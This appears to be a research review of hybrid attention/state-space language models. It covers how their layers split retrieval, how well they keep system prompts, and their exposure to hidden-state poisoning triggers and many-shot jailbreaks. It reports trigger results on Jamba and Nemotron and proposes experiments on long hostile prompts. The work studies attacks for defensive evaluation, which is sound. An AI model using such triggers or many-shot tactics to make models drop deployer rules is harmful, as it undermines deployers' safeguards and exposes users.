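Removing part of a network can damage abilities unrelated to that part. When Borobia and colleagues removed the six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 48.9 to 21.4 per cent, slightly below guessing. But removing six random layers did just as much harm, leaving an average score of 20.6 per cent across their five benchmarks, compared with 21.0 per cent after removing the attention layers. The drop is therefore weak evidence about what attention does in that model.

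Jamba gives better evidence that attention has a specialised role. Without attention, it lost about 42 points on MMLU but only about 7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, so the model still worked. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), disabling the final lookup in just nine of Zamba2-7B's attention heads cut its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent but left its accuracy on general-knowledge tests at 70 per cent.

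The same division appears in a model designed around it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) starts from Llama-3.2-1B, an attention model with 512 heads, keeps the 20 that mattered most for looking up values, and converts the other 492 into fixed-state units. The paper then removes the new model's heads and fixed-state units one at a time, and finds that 11 of the 20 attention heads are critical for retrieval but only 5 of the 492 fixed-state units are.

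### How the two kinds of layer divide a lookup

Kale and colleagues avoided damaging the models by replacing internal signals instead of deleting them. They gave twelve models short two-step puzzles. For example, a puzzle might state that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, then ask where the ball is. The model must first identify Alice as the ball's owner, then find her location.

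They copied the model's internal representation of the last token from this puzzle into a second one, in which Alice is in the garden. If the copied representation already contained the answer, the model should favour "office". If it contained only the instruction to look up Alice, the model should favour "garden", because it would do the lookup in the new puzzle.

In Nemotron-H and in Granite-H, a hybrid from IBM, representations taken just before the last attention layer mainly pushed the model towards the garden, while those taken just after it pushed the model towards the office. That layer had converted the name into an answer. Across Nemotron-H, the attention layers did 95 per cent of this conversion, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that pass information between tokens.

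The fixed-state layers supplied the name to look up. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of certain fixed-state layers with outputs from a puzzle about Bob, all four hybrids they tested this way partly switched to looking up Bob. Hidden state poisoning could exploit this. An attacker's text can't alter cache entries that the model has already written, but it could disturb the fixed-state layers that determine what to look up. The model might then fail to retrieve the rule, even though it is still in the cache. Kale and colleagues did not test attacks.

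They also found that attention does not do all the retrieval. Some hybrids have fixed-state layers after their last attention layer. When the researchers wrote a different fact into those layers' states, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in some of the seven hybrids tested. A factor of 2.7 would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 23 per cent. Three of the hybrids showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained which ones did. Michalak and Abreu's claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore slightly too strong.

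### How much attention is enough

Borobia and colleagues cite experiments on 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, in which hybrids recalled about as well as transformers when they had three to six linear-attention layers for each full attention layer. Most of the sequential hybrids in the table are in or near that range. Jamba has seven, but it still found the hidden information every time in Michalak and Abreu's test when its attention was intact.

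A model's ability to retrieve a system prompt depends on how far back its attention layers reach, as well as on the ratio of attention layers to fixed-state layers. RecurrentGemma's attention layers cover only the latest 2,048 tokens. If a user pastes in a 3,000-token document, those layers can no longer attend to the deployer's rule in the system prompt, and the model has to rely on its fixed states or on traces of the rule in more recent tokens. RecurrentGemma has more attention layers than Jamba, but Jamba's cover the whole prompt, so Jamba should be better at looking up a distant rule.

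The arrangement of the layers also affects recall. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models on the same data, including hybrids with a 2,048-token attention window. Sequential hybrids recalled better from shorter texts and parallel hybrids from longer ones. The correlation between recall and performance on ordinary text was only 0.54, so a deployer can't rely on general language scores to tell whether a model will remember its instructions.

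### A system prompt that stays within reach

In a hybrid with full attention layers, system-prompt tokens keep their cache entries however much text follows, so the gradual fading that affects a pure fixed-state model should matter much less. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) state that the models' attention layers use no positional embeddings. This may give Nemotron 3 a further advantage, because distance alone does not lower the weight these layers give to an old token, although the fixed-state layers can still supply information about position.

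However, the retrieval experiments are an easier test than following a system prompt, because their questions name the item the model has to find. A customer who asks a bank's assistant about someone else's account will not mention the rule against discussing other people's accounts, so the model has to identify the rule as relevant before it can look it up. Li and colleagues found that attention models drift from their system prompts even when every word is still in the cache, and there is no obvious reason to expect a hybrid to do better.

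Timing is another difference. Michalak and Abreu blocked RecurrentGemma-2B's attention to the hidden information only while the model wrote its answer, and accuracy fell from 50.3 to 3.7 per cent. When they blocked all attention while the model read the prompt and restored it for the answer, accuracy rose to 68.8 per cent. The model evidently looked up the information when it answered. A lookup at that point would be soon enough for a rule such as "Answer in French", but too late for one about how to read documents.

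### Learning from harmful examples

Attention layers also keep every exchange in a many-shot prompt. If forgetting limits a fixed-state model to the equivalent of its last 32 examples, adding full attention layers could remove that limit and bring the hybrid's curve close to an attention model's. The hybrid would not need many of these layers, because in Anil and colleagues' simplified account of the attack, a single attention head averages over the examples, and Jamba-Mini has 128 heads.

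But the evidence that attention restores this kind of learning is weaker than the evidence that it restores recall. Ordinary prediction in hybrids depends heavily on the fixed-state layers. Borobia and colleagues found that the perplexity of Falcon-H1-0.5B, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token, went from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the fixed-state Mamba-2 units. If the fixed-state layers are also mainly responsible for continuing a simple pattern, such as an assistant that always complies, a hybrid could recall exact details like an attention model and still give recent examples more weight than old ones.

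Jamba's loss of 42 points on MMLU could mean that learning from examples depends on attention, since Michalak and Abreu included five examples in each prompt. The loss could also come from the lettered answer format, which Waleffe and colleagues found difficult for Mamba-2. The GLUE prompts contained no examples, so those results don't test learning from examples. Researchers would have to vary the number of examples with the attention on and off to separate the two explanations.

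Hybrids also let an attacker fit more exchanges into a prompt. A million tokens would hold about 2,900 exchanges of 340 tokens each, compared with 205 in the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for malicious requests. The fixed-state layers reduce the compute needed to process such long prompts.

### Jamba and Nemotron under poisoning triggers

RoBench-25, the memory test built from paper abstracts, provides the most direct evidence of whether attention layers protect a hybrid from hidden state poisoning. Le Mercier and colleagues ran Jamba-1.7-Mini with all seven plain-language triggers and all four combinations of warning and reminder. The model scored between 0.992 and 1.000 in every case, where 0.992 corresponds to one wrong answer in 240.

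Nemotron 3 Nano was less consistent. Le Mercier and colleagues tested it with the reminder and restricted its output to "True" or "False" to prevent it from reasoning before answering. It scored 0.892 without a trigger, with 13 wrong answers in 240. With six of the triggers it scored higher, between 0.900 and 1.000. Text that erases memory should not improve recall, so the score without a trigger probably reflects something other than forgetting, such as how the model handled the format of the question.

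The seventh trigger, which caused the scoring error on Mamba, lowered Nemotron's score to 0.683, or 38 wrong answers. The same error may have contributed here, but it can't have affected every answer, because the score would then have been zero. If the drop is real, it is the only sign in these tests that an ordinary sentence can make a hybrid lose part of a document.

These results fit the idea that attention layers protect against poisoning, but they don't isolate the cause. Jamba and Nemotron are also much larger than Mamba-2.8b and are instruction-tuned, which could account for much of the difference. Instruction tuning could also account for much of the difference with SmolLM3-3B.

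To find out whether a trigger poisons Jamba's fixed states, researchers could borrow Kale and colleagues' method and replace the states after a trigger with those Jamba reaches when harmless text stands in the same place. If the two sets of states differ greatly but the answers stay the same, the attention layers are making up for the damage. If the states hardly differ, the trigger never poisoned them. Switching off Jamba's attention would not settle the question, because Jamba would probably fail the memory test with or without a trigger.

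Jamba failed completely only against the optimised trigger with the special end-of-text token, which also defeated Pythia. Le Mercier and colleagues note that special tokens can disrupt attention layers. This disruption would be especially harmful in a hybrid whose fixed-state layers have not learned to retrieve anything themselves.

Nemotron's score of 0.958 with the special token does not establish that it is safer than Jamba. Le Mercier and colleagues appear to have given Nemotron the token by itself, while the trigger that defeated Jamba was a longer sequence they had optimised. They left an automated search for triggers against Nemotron to future work. In addition, a string that marks the end of a text in one model's vocabulary may be ordinary text in another's.

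### Testing hybrids on long hostile prompts

Neither RoBench-25 nor the injection test on Jamba measures whether a hybrid keeps following a deployer's rule through a long conversation, or how its refusals change after hundreds of harmful examples. The claims that attention layers preserve system prompts and restore vulnerability to many-shot jailbreaking are therefore inferences from harmless tasks.

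The Nemotron models would be good candidates for such a test. NVIDIA included safety tasks in Ultra's reinforcement learning and has released both the base model and the finished one, so researchers could compare the model with and without safety training.

Michalak and Abreu's method of hiding selected tokens from attention could then show whether the attack works through the attention layers or the fixed states. Researchers would hide the harmful examples from the attention layers, while the model reads the prompt and while it answers, and leave the fixed-state layers untouched. Any remaining rise in compliance would have to come through the fixed states. Hiding the system prompt in the same way would show whether the states alone can preserve a rule. Researchers would also need to hide an equal amount of harmless text as a control, since blocking attention could itself weaken refusals.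 Because the test compares a hybrid with itself, differences in size, data and safety training could not explain the result.
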